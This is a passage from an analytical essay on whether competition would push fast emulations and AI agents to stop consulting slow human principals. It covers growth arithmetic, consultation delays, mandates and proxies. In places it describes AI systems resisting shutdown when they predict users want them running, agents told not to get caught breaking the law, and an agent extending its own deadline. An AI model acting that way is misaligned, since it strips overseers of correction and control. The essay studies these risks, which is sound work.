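Finally, he thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefits Shulman describes. Farmers have long accepted that they might starve if their land didn't yield enough. Before it was created, an em could similarly agree to receive a fixed stock of resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. This would create some selection for ems who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than would be needed to produce a superorganism's devotion. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or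 enslaving them, so applying those rights among copies of one person would cost little extra.

The objection about lost learning holds against a single template for the whole economy, but Shulman's method doesn't need one. An owner can save one state after training a tax lawyer and another after training a bridge designer, then copy each for its own trade. Each trade would then have its own line of copies made from a fixed template, which is close to what Hanson concedes. But a line would stop learning on the job until somebody trained a new template, which would matter little in routine work and a great deal in research.

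AI systems may avoid even that drawback. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn, through summaries or direct changes to its own network. He says he isn't describing emulations, and he gives this scenario only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, because a company that grows too large risks losing touch with what customers want.

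Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, poses a more serious challenge to Hanson's argument about scale. Dai argues that firms stop growing largely because their members want different things, which makes monitoring, bargaining and internal politics more expensive as the firm expands. If every worker were a copy of an AI that tried to do what one person wanted, most of those costs would vanish and firms could become much larger. Dai thinks some countries might put their whole economy under one such AI and outcompete those that refused. Unlike Shulman's superorganisms, these copies would cooperate because they served the same principal, but they would still have to wait for that principal's answers.

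Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a related question, whether headquarters or local managers should own a firm's branches. Let *λ* be how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs the branches together, and let *α* be the fraction of its uncoordinated value that the manager could still get alone. The manager's incentive to invest effort includes a term *λ*/6 if headquarters owns the branches, and 1/6 + *α*/2 if the managers do. The other terms are the same, and headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner. Central ownership therefore produces more whenever

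*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value, central direction would have to make the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to be sure of outperforming local ownership. But if running a branch requires knowledge that only its manager can hold, local ownership always does better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this obstacle to central direction by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

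Copying would do something similar for emulations. Headquarters could own a copy of the branch manager, including knowledge the manager couldn't put into words. This weakens Hanson's point that local adaptation keeps organisations small, though headquarters would still have to coordinate many specialists it couldn't merge. The model explains who would own things, and its managers remain self-interested, so it supports larger organisations but not Shulman's claim that their members would sacrifice themselves.

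Hanson's point about contracts holds up best, and it also undermines Shulman's argument about rival countries. If ordinary contracts deliver most of the gains, a country that bans self-sacrificing superorganisms but allows contracts gives up only the rest. That loss could still compound if it slowed growth every month, but the pressure to abandon the ban would be much weaker than Shulman suggests.

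A contract could also require an em to consult its principals before certain decisions. Enforcement would have to work at the em's speed, because if a human court took a week to act, an em running a thousand times faster than a human would have 19 subjective years to ignore the clause. With adequate enforcement, though, an em could consult its principals because the contract required it, even if it felt no particular attachment to them.

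## Whether competition selects values or only behaviour

Competition acts on behaviour, because a line of copies grows or shrinks according to what its members do, whatever they feel while doing it. A value can therefore survive competition if its holder can set it aside when it becomes a disadvantage and return to it later. Leisure might be such a value. Consultation is a harder case, and how much that matters depends partly on how quickly small differences in growth compound.

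### The arithmetic of a growth penalty

The growth penalty, written *d*, is the fraction by which one type grows more slowly than its rival. While the faster type doubles *n* times, the slower type doubles (1 − *d*) × *n* times. The slower type's odds are its size divided by the size of the faster type, so

new odds = old odds ÷ 2^(*d* × *n*).

With *d* = 0.1, the slower type's odds halve after ten doublings of the faster type. That takes ten months if the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects of an em economy, and 150 years if it doubles every 15 years, which is much closer to today's pace. With a smaller penalty, the halving takes proportionally longer.

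| Growth penalty *d* | Doublings that halve the odds | Time if the economy doubles monthly | Time if it doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 months | 30 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 months | 150 years |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 8 years | 1,500 years |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 83 years | 15,000 years |

The time selection takes also depends on the starting share. If 99 of every 100 minds start out consulting their principals, a penalty of 0.1 takes about 66 doublings to reduce them to half the population. That is five and a half years in the fast economy and about a thousand years in the slow one. The consulting minds could grow in number the whole time while their share falls, which is the milder of Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted.

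The speed-up *s* doesn't appear in the formula. Selection depends on how many times the economy doubles, and Hanson's reasoning about hardware implies that faster thinking adds little to that number. But in the ten months it takes to halve the odds, a team running at a thousand times human speed would experience centuries, in which it could change its habits, leaders or views. Any of these changes might easily outweigh selection.

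The formula also assumes that *d* stays constant and that the doublings continue. Bostrom notes in a footnote that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the elapsed time. Its total resources would then grow as the cube of the time, so after 1,000 years of expansion it would need about another 9,000 to double them ten more times. Selection would slow as growth did, unless the faster type began taking what the slower type already had.

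### Which firms and investors survive

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets eliminate firms that don't maximise profit. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the fact that managers can't know which action will earn the most. Some firms make a profit anyway, through skill or luck. They survive and others copy them, so an economist can predict what surviving firms will look like without assuming that anybody aimed at the result. Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) uses selection to defend treating firms as if they maximised profit. Friedman argued that a firm that behaved very differently would tend to lose resources, whether its manager relied on calculation, habit or chance.

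Both arguments concern how firms behave, whatever their managers' motives. Alchian's test is easier to pass than Friedman's because a firm only has to make a profit against its actual rivals. If every firm in a trade stops to consult, none is at a disadvantage.

A firm can sometimes afford to consult even when its rivals don't. A patent or a good location may bring in more than the firm needs to stay in business, and it can spend part of the surplus on waiting for answers. A firm may also serve customers who pay extra for checked work. Its disadvantage then shrinks as it narrows its business to those customers, and the two types of firm can coexist stably with *d* at zero.

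Owners can also absorb the cost themselves. Suppose a firm earns 8% a year on its capital, of which the owner spends 3% and reinvests 5%. Consultation cuts the return to 7%. If the owner keeps spending 3%, the firm grows at 4% instead of 5%, and *d* is 0.2. If the owner spends 2% instead, the firm grows as fast as before. Selection depends on the effect on growth, so an owner who values being consulted can pay for it by spending less on other things. This stops working once the cost exceeds what the owner was spending. It also requires an owner with money to spare, which an em on subsistence wages doesn't have, though whoever owns its hardware might.

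*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies the related question of which people keep their wealth in the long run. Its cleanest result is for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these markets, whether a consumer survives or vanishes depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their other tastes. For example, suppose two investors earn the same return, but one keeps 99% of her wealth each year and the other keeps 98%. After a century, her wealth relative to his is about 2.8 times what it was at the start, regardless of what either of them bought.

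When consumers are equally patient, the market favours those who use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, provided they initially gave the truth a nonzero probability. This could help owners who consult people who know things the team doesn't.

That result comes close to proving that competition doesn't select among people's goals, but it depends on complete markets. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, tastes can affect who survives, and the market may no longer eliminate people with worse beliefs. In a later paper they show that their conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish. Real markets are incomplete, and a market for ems would be too, since it's hard to imagine who would insure a firm against every way its copies might go wrong.

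### Competing now and enjoying it later

Very different values can produce the same successful behaviour. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, our descendants would evolve to have more children than we do. They might come to want children for their own sake or develop an instinctive aversion to birth control. Religious belief can have the same effect. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who see large families as a divine blessing, had about nine children per woman according to a 1953 study he cites.

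Christiano (2013), an AI researcher, draws an optimistic conclusion from a similar idea in *Why might the future be good?* He argues that selection favours patience rather than selfishness as such, which fits Blume and Easley's result for complete markets. He reasons that anybody who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Somebody who hopes to fill the universe with happy people would first match a rival's expansion, or join with others to stop it, and spend their share afterwards.

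The most serious objection to the claim that competition would leave minds with nothing but a taste for work is that it could select for behaviour without selecting for values. An em who loves music could work as hard as one who doesn't, save the proceeds, and take up the piano once the competition was over.

Christiano admits that history hasn't looked like this, and offers two explanations. The first is that animals mostly don't reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them immediate drives, and organisations that like growth for its own sake expand more easily than those that have to reason their way to it. The second is that values get lost between generations. Parents can't copy their values into their children, and a foundation has to hire staff, who gradually pull it towards the views of the general population.

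Emulation would remove much of the second obstacle, because a copy starts out with everything the original valued. It wouldn't remove the first, because an emulated person would still have a person's drives, and might find it very hard to put off rest for eight subjective centuries and still want it at the end. Saved states would help, since the clan could revive a copy from before the race. Otherwise the plan depends on unusual self-control, and selection would favour ems who never wanted the rest and so didn't need self-control.

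On the other hand, Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop that human values came out of Malthusian competition, which keeps populations near the limit of their resources. If so, something must be wrong with a model in which such competition can only destroy values like ours. This is a fair point against treating bare drudgery as inevitable, but it is weak evidence about ems, because their workplaces would reward different habits from those that ancestral bands rewarded.

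Dai also suggested, in the comments on Christiano's essay, that stable, far-sighted planners might arrive only after a lot of selection had already happened, or might be too inefficient to survive against other kinds of mind. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, but he put the probability that people would handle it between 50% and 90%.

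Christiano (2019) later stated the idea more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any plan an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use a matching plan to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If humans held 99% of the world's resources and such an AI held 1%, the humans could split into 99 groups, each following the AI's plan, and should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

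In space settlement, for example, postponement might be only a slight disadvantage. A self-copying probe on its way to another galaxy would have to carry vast amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing. Adding an instruction to build pleasant societies once the frontier had moved on would barely change its weight or speed. Any small disadvantage would have limited time to accumulate, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

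In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) imagines rivals that could defeat this strategy. He calls them "locusts", and their only goal is to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which patient settlers wouldn't do because they have other uses for the galaxy. The settlers couldn't offer a truce either, because it would require the locusts to give up the only thing they care about. How bad this is depends on the physics of space travel and war, on which Carlsmith says he is no expert. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, in which case the settlers could keep most of what they had reached.

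### Why consultation cannot wait

A team can postpone its holidays and still take them at the end, but it can't postpone consulting its principals, because consultation constrains how it makes a decision at the time. If it builds a factory today and plans to ask them about it in ten years, it has built the factory without consulting them.

The principals can decide later how to spend the winnings, which is what Christiano means by flexible influence. But they have to decide before the team acts whether it should break a promise, ruin a competitor or release a dangerous machine.

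The patience objection therefore shows that a team can lose less growth to consulting, but not that it can avoid the loss. Suppose that asking about everything takes away a tenth of a team's growth, and that a fifth of the waiting concerns decisions nobody could undo. If the team puts off the other questions, and the loss falls in proportion, *d* drops from 0.1 to 0.02. Its odds then take fifty doublings to halve instead of ten. This assumes that the team can tell which decisions are irreversible before it makes them.

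Carlsmith lists moral constraints as one reason agents with good values might lose, since a competitor may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when they are not. He adds that less reflective or less cautious agents might gain an edge even while making mistakes by their own standards. A team that won't act without permission has a similar disadvantage, and it can't make up for this by planning to be scrupulous afterwards.

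Besides causing delay, consultation makes a team vulnerable through the people it consults, a weakness that a team with a fixed goal of its own does not have. Christiano notes that "do what this human wants" is a simple goal for an AI only if the human is still around. A rival could therefore threaten the people a team consults, or manipulate them into wanting something else. They could protect themselves by cutting off nearly all contact with the outside world, but Christiano doubts that people would accept this.

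A team that stops consulting its principals under competitive pressure may still value consultation and sincerely intend to resume it. It would fare the same in competition as a team that never cared, and its principals would find it hard to tell the difference. In either case, they are not consulted in the meantime.

Whether an agreement could help depends on what the principals want. Carlsmith separates races that leave everyone worse off from contests in which one side's values put it at a disadvantage. If the principals of all the rival teams would rather be consulted, and each gives that up only because the others have, they would all gain from a rule that made every team wait to consult its principals. If some principals don't mind being left out, they have no reason to sign.

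### Authorising the team in advance

The principals could instead tell the team once, at the start, to run things as it sees fit until a certain date. The team would then be acting on their instructions the whole time, with no delay after the first day. Such arrangements are common. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard for their children. The parents' values still direct the guard's work.

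Dai and Christiano argued over a very similar question in the comments on the 2019 essay. Dai thought there was a fundamental tension between an AI respecting its user's short-term preferences and competing over the long run, because users make mistakes that a ruthless rival would exploit. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something more like making money for the user and ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences. He suspected that, because the term "short-term preferences" was vague, Christiano was relying on narrow ones when arguing that the AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

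The same difficulty applies to principals who write a mandate for a fast team. If they allow only a few specified actions, the team must keep stopping to ask for permission. If they allow nearly anything, it can compete, but they give up most of their say until the mandate ends. They could include rules, such as a ban on building certain weapons, which the team can follow without waiting for an answer. But rules cover only what the principals thought of in advance, and they can still put the team at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow them.

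At high speeds, the principals would have to anticipate a great deal. For a team running at a thousand times human speed, a mandate of one clock day lasts about 2.7 subjective years, comparable to a term of office, and a one-year mandate lasts a thousand subjective years. By the end of that year, the team's instructions would be as old to it as documents from before the Norman Conquest are to us.

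A team might fill the gaps by predicting what its principals would say. Christiano expects an AI that understands people well to be right about this on average. Dai pointed out that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it were convinced the user really wanted it to keep running. Christiano replied that users also want an AI they can correct, so a good prediction would take that into account. That may well be true, but a user who is never asked has no way to find out that the AI predicted wrongly.

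Delegation also needs an end point. Patient settlers can stop racing when there is nowhere left to go, but a mandate may expire while rivals are still competing just as hard, and the case for renewing it will then be as strong as the original case for granting it. Other things equal, competition will favour principals who are willing to go longer without being consulted. Those who insist on being consulted every day will lose ground to those content with once a year, even if both teams consist of copies of the same person.

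## What it costs a fast team to consult slow people

How much ground principals lose by insisting on being consulted depends mainly on how long they take to answer. Suppose a team with speed-up *s* does *w* subjective hours of work, asks its principals a question, and pauses until the answer arrives. The work takes *w*/*s* hours of clock time and the wait takes *L* hours, the consultation delay. Effective speed is the subjective work the team does per hour of clock time, so

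effective speed = *w* / (*w*/*s* + *L*).

These figures are calculated, since nobody has such a team to observe. A team at *s* = 1,000 that asks one question per subjective working week (*w* = 40) does a week's work in 2.4 minutes of clock time. If it waits an hour for each answer, its effective speed is about 38, and if it waits a day, about 1.7.

The team does at most *w* hours of work for each wait of *L*, so its effective speed can't exceed *w*/*L*, which is 40 when the answer takes an hour. Doubling the team's speed-up to 2,000 would raise its effective speed only from 38.5 to 39.2. Halving the wait instead would raise it to 74.

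A team with an effective speed of 1.7 is still faster than a human office. The formula counts all 168 hours of the week, so an employee who works 40 of them has an effective speed of 0.24. The fast team therefore does seven working weeks of work in each calendar week, even if it waits a day for every answer. An equally fast rival that never stops to wait does 4,200.

To keep half its speed, a team has to spend as much clock time working as waiting, which means *w* = *sL*. At *s* = 1,000, that is 1,000 subjective hours of work between questions if an answer takes an hour, and about 2.7 subjective years if it takes a day. If the principals are an electorate and a vote takes two weeks to organise, the team has to work for 38 subjective years between votes.

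The delay also depends on how busy the principals are. With a one-hour wait, the team in the example sends them 23 questions every 24 hours, each covering about a week of the team's work. One person couldn't keep up, so the principals would have to work in shifts or let the questions pile up, which would lengthen *L*.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know this kind of ceiling as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job can run on *N* processors at once and the rest cannot, the job runs faster by a factor of

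1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*),

which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). For a human-speed team with *w* = 40 and *L* = 1, waiting takes up one hour in every 41. Speeding up the team alone can therefore never complete the cycle more than 41 times faster.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. In this model, the agent can't predict what the human wants for some fraction of the decisions in any task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the task's size. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is largely built into the assumptions, and tests it only in simulations.

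Part of the model helps to estimate *w*. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To give each stretch between checks at least an 80% chance of success, someone must check every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. A more reliable team can therefore work longer between questions, which helps it far more than thinking faster.

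Liang counts human effort, though, and a fast team's main problem is waiting. If a principal needs ten minutes to decide but replies the next morning, Liang counts only the ten minutes, although the team has waited overnight.

Amdahl's law also assumes that doing more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this in a model of AI research. AI does a share *α* of the tasks, and human researchers concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited computing power for the automated tasks, research output can't exceed what the humans would produce alone by more than a factor of

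(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If tasks can't substitute at all, *σ* is zero and the limit is 1/(1 − *α*), as in Amdahl's law. Automating nine-tenths of the tasks then multiplies output at most tenfold. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. By the same reasoning, a fast team that wants advice on which of five designs to build could build all five. It couldn't make up for a missing permission this way.

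The closest published parallel to the *w*/*L* ceiling is in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In this model, an improvement in AI speeds up AI research, but only after a delay *τ*, the time it takes to build the improvement into a successor system. Each cycle multiplies a small improvement by a factor *R*. As research gets faster, the growth rate of the improvement approaches ln *R* / *τ* and can't exceed it. If *R* is 2 and *τ* is 30 days, the improvement can't double in less than 30 days, however fast the researchers think.

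Burtsev lists human review among the bottlenecks that could tighten as research speeds up. In his model, review reduces the share of improvements that get through, which lowers *R*, and the process stops amplifying improvements once *R* falls below 1. Slow principals would therefore do more damage by letting good proposals lapse than by approving them all late.

### Idle hardware and lost time

Waiting takes a fast team a lot of time but little hardware. An em's hardware cost rises with its speed, so a paused em needs little more than storage. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's estimate of the storage cost. He compared the prices of computing and memory to find the speed at which an em's memory would cost as much as its thinking. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle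 estimate, storing an em for a day costs as much as running it at human speed for about nine millionths of a second. Even at the top of the range, it costs less than running the em at human speed for a tenth of a second.

While a team waits for an answer, its hardware can run other teams. With a one-hour wait, the team in the example uses its machines for 2.4 minutes in every 62.4, so 26 such teams could take turns on the same machines and together do as much work as one team that never stopped. This works only if the 26 projects don't need each other's results and minds can be swapped in and out cheaply, and Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that swapping could be expensive. Research may also be hard to divide up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to work in parallel may matter much more if automation makes research inputs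 grow extremely quickly.

But each of the 26 projects takes 26 times as long as it would if its team never stopped, and the cost of finishing late depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose a project pays a fixed sum when it finishes, and invested money grows as fast as the economy. If the economy doubles every 30 days, a payment that arrives *t* days late is worth 2^(−*t*/30) times what it would have been worth on time.

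| Delay | Value lost if the economy doubles every 30 days | Value lost if it doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 1 day | 2.3% | 0.013% |
| 2 weeks | 28% | 0.18% |

Delays add up, so ten one-day waits in a row cost about 21% in the fast economy.

The same figures imply a growth penalty. Suppose a line of copies that would double every 30 days stops growing for one day per doubling while it waits for an answer. Its doubling time becomes 31 days, *d* is about 0.03, and its odds against a rival that never stops halve in about two and a half years. If it stops for two weeks per doubling, *d* is about 0.32 and the odds halve in about three months. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, with the same two-week stop per doubling, the odds would take almost 6,000 years to halve.

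Selection against consulting is therefore strong when the economy grows fast and waiting delays that growth. It is also strong in any race that rewards only the winner, however slowly the economy grows. A project that needs 10,000 subjective hours takes our team ten hours of clock time if it never asks, and about eleven days if it asks every 40 subjective hours and waits an hour of clock time for each answer. If a patent goes to the first team to finish, a team that asks loses it to one that doesn't. Hanson expects faster ems to be worth paying for not only in races but also in projects that last a substantial fraction of the economy's doubling time.

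Selection against consulting slow principals is weak when the team is already waiting for something slower. A team that asks a question while its factory is making parts loses no time if the answer arrives before the parts are ready. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar case in AI research, a ten-week project in which an AI agent designed and tested neural networks. About 90% of the time went on training runs or queueing for hardware. An agent that thought infinitely fast would still have needed about nine weeks, and a human could have answered many questions during a training run without delaying the project.

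For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each think 30 times faster than a human. Forethought concluded that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour as only one possible bottleneck, alongside computing power and data.

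Human review can still become the slowest step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code with AI. It also points out that more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner. A team that answers to the public would therefore face delays that hiring more reviewers couldn't shorten. The team could tolerate these delays more easily if it had a long lead over its rivals.

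### Ways to shorten the wait

Consider the harder case, in which *s* = 1,000, *w* = 40 and every answer takes a day.

| What the team does | Effective speed |
|---|---|
| Pauses for every answer | 1.7 |
| Works ahead on guesses that are right 90% of the time | 16 |
| Asks a tenth as often | 16 |
| Works for one clock day under a mandate, then waits a day for a new one | 500 |
| Asks proxies who run at its own speed and deliberate for 40 subjective hours | 500 |
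| Pauses for every answer but runs at only ten times human speed | 1.4 |

A fast team can work ahead by guessing the slow person's answer and carrying on while it waits. If the guess is right, the team loses no time. If it is wrong, the team discards the work it has done since asking and loses the full delay, *L*. If the team guesses right with probability *P*, its average delay per question falls from *L* to (1 − *P*)*L*.

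AI engineers already use this technique to speed up software agents. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) gives a rule for when to use it. An operator who cares most about speed works ahead whenever *P* times the value of the time saved is at least (1 − *P*) times the cost of the wasted work.

Suppose our team's project is worth a million dollars and a day's work costs $5,000 in hardware. If the economy doubles every 30 days, saving a day is worth about $23,000, so working ahead on a guess at the slow person's answer pays if the guess has at least an 18% chance of being right. If the economy doubles every 15 years, saving a day is worth about $130, and the guess needs about a 97.5% chance of being right.

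Working ahead saves time by using more hardware. At 90% accuracy, the team keeps the work from only about 16 of every 1,000 subjective hours, so each useful hour takes about 60 times as much hardware as it would if the team paused. An em firm whose income barely covers its upkeep couldn't afford the extra hardware.

Working ahead also can't cover actions that nobody can undo. Fareed rules it out for steps such as sending an email or charging a card, whatever the odds. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap AI model carries out read-only steps and stops at the first one that would change anything. A stronger model then reviews the sequence and discards everything from the first bad step onwards, because the later steps rest on a mistake.

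The principals keep their veto, but using it becomes more painful, because after a day's wait it means telling the team to throw away 2.7 subjective years of work. A team can avoid this by working on something unrelated while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets agents do this while a request for approval is pending. Switching tasks keeps the team busy but doesn't advance the held-up project.

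A team that asks only about large decisions, and so asks a tenth as often, is just as fast as one that guesses right 90% of the time, and it doesn't waste hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule that an agent should ask a human when its estimated chance of success is too low, when it can't undo the action, or when the cost exceeds its spending limit.

Asking less often may even produce better work than asking about everything. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, had an AI system write machine-learning papers on ten topics with different amounts of human help:

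| Human involvement | Average quality out of 10 | Finished papers scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25% |
| Six key decisions | 7.3 | 87.5% |
| Every phase boundary | 4.9 | 43% |
| Approval at every stage | 5.2 | 50% |

Which decisions the humans were consulted on mattered more than how many. But the best result rests on eight finished papers, and Liu and colleagues report different numbers of interventions in their table and their text. The humans also supplied expertise, such as a plan for a smaller, more feasible experiment. Principals who know less than the team would have less to offer.

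The principals lose control over which questions they are asked. In one of the runs without human help, the AI system compared eight statistical methods and got identical results for all of them. It finished the paper anyway, and its automatic check passed the numbers because they were real measurements. A team that consults its principals only when it has doubts would not have asked them about these results.

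**Delegating in advance.** A mandate is a very large *w*. It can't cover every situation, but it already works for short jobs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five AI research runs that each produced a first draft after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, without asking for permission or receiving research advice. In three of the runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. These errors were harmless, but absent principals can't correct an agent that misreads their instructions.

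A fast team could consult emulations of ordinary people, if some agreed to be emulated. A panel of these copies could run at the team's speed, deliberate for a working week and answer in 2.4 minutes of ordinary time. Hanson describes a "safe" that would help when the evidence is confidential. Two people each put in a short-lived copy, the copies discuss the evidence, and only one bit of information comes out. A fast leader could use this to reassure wary citizens, who would learn that their copies approved but not why. The citizens would still have to trust whoever chose the evidence.

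A standing panel would drift away from the people it represents, since at *s* = 1,000 it lives through about 82 years in a month. Fresh copies from a saved state would avoid the drift but would depend on the team for news of everything since the scan.

AI models of the public would avoid the need for scans, but they would have to predict people accurately. In Liang's simulation, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units when the agent can infer nothing about what the human wants to 0.15 when it infers 90% of it. At 99%, effort is 0.06, most of which is checking. Accuracy is an input to the simulation, though, and a real model would probably do worst on questions that nobody has yet considered. A fast team would run into many of those.

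The principals could test the proxies by answering some of the questions themselves. If the team waited a day for the principals on one question in a hundred and got instant proxy answers to the rest, its effective speed would be about 143. It would not be consulting its principals on the other 99, however well the proxies predicted their answers.

**Slowing the team.** Running at ten times human speed instead of a thousand reduces the team's effective speed only from 1.7 to 1.4, because it already spent nearly all its time waiting. A one-day wait would then last ten subjective days instead of 2.7 years, so the team could more easily stay in touch with its principals. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that an em could instead talk to slow partners through a separate, slower process while the rest of its mind ran fast. That would make conversation easier, but answers would come no sooner.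 Slowing down delays work that needs no permission the most, since a team at full speed would finish it a hundred times sooner.

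## How far the argument applies to AI agents

The formula for effective speed applies to any fast worker with slow principals, including AI agents and ems. But the selection argument also depends on where the workers get their values and who decides to copy them, and AI agents differ from ems on both points.

Most AI agents today are language models connected to software tools. A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the file can copy, pause, delete or speed up the model, as an em's owner could. Copies also vary, because customers give them different instructions and tools.

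| | Emulations | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Those of the original person | Whatever results from training on human writing and then on the developer's own tasks |
| How variants arise | Scans of different people, and the copies' later experience | New designs, retraining and customers' instructions |
| Who decides to make another copy | The em, its clan or whoever owns it | The developer or a customer |
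| Who keeps the earnings | The em, which pays for its hardware, or its owner | The developer or a customer |
| How an employer gets a different temperament | Mostly by choosing a different person | By retraining the model or changing its instructions |

Hanson's wage argument begins with a lawyer who agrees to be copied. AI agents can be copied without their consent, so competition doesn't favour agents that find life worthwhile on low pay. Competition still pushes the price of their work towards the cost of hardware, which is the part of the argument that matters most to the humans they compete with.

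Hanson's predictions about temperament apply least well to AI agents, because they rest on data about productive people. His claims about hard work and isolation are also much weaker for agents. Agents don't need rest, so no line of agents gains an advantage by giving it up. There is also no strong reason to think that a language model needs company, although it learned to write from people who do.

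The claim about consultation applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because it depends on delay rather than psychology. It is therefore the part of the argument that fits them best, though Hanson and Shulman barely discussed it.

### What fitness means for an AI agent

For an em, fitness mostly means how many copies employers order. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defines the fitness of an AI system more broadly, as the degree to which it spreads, whether by copying or imitation. In his example, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

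Selection among agent behaviours begins in training. The training procedure scores the model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common, so a behaviour's fitness is the score it earns. If no human is available to answer questions during a training task, an agent that stops to ask never finishes and scores badly.

If people give the scores, the result depends on whether they like being asked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that training on the approval of people whose judgement has deteriorated could produce systems that increasingly encourage the weak oversight they receive. It proposes checking approval ratings against independent measures of how well people oversee the system.

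When developers choose which models to release, build on and retire, a model is fit if the next version inherits its weights, training data or design. When customers choose between agents, an agent's fitness is how much work they give it. A hospital may want an agent that asks before changing a prescription, while a trading firm may want one that acts without waiting for approval. Across the market, a way of using agents spreads when the firms that adopt it grow or other firms copy it.

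Hendrycks bases his general account on the Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory that doesn't refer to genes. Let *z* be 1 for an agent that consults its principals and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *w* be the number of successors an agent leaves. The share of agents that consult then changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the average difference between an agent's successors and the agent itself. The first term measures selection, and it is negative if consulting agents leave fewer successors. The second measures change between an agent and its successors, which is zero for exact copies.

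Suppose half of all agents consult, and they leave 95 successors for every 100 that the others leave. Selection alone lowers their share from 50% to 48.7% in one round. But if developers retrain one in forty of the other agents' successors to consult, the share stays at 50%. If they retrain more than one in twenty in every round, eventually nearly all agents will consult. Modest, steady retraining can therefore reverse a 5% disadvantage. This is much harder with ems because their owners can make only limited changes to them. Retraining can just as easily push the other way, so the outcome depends heavily on what developers want.

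### Hendrycks on selfish agents

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal spread), which match the first three premises of the argument about ems. He argues that AI development will meet all three and that selection will favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends this.

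In one of his examples, a company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also profit from breaking the law undetected. By the same reasoning, an agent allowed to act without approval has an advantage over one that isn't. But extra options help only an agent that uses them well, and customers who learn about the bad uses may go elsewhere.

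Hendrycks also imagines people giving up oversight voluntarily. At first they check an AI's work carefully, but after months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. This could happen even with an unselfish agent, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on his claim about selfishness.

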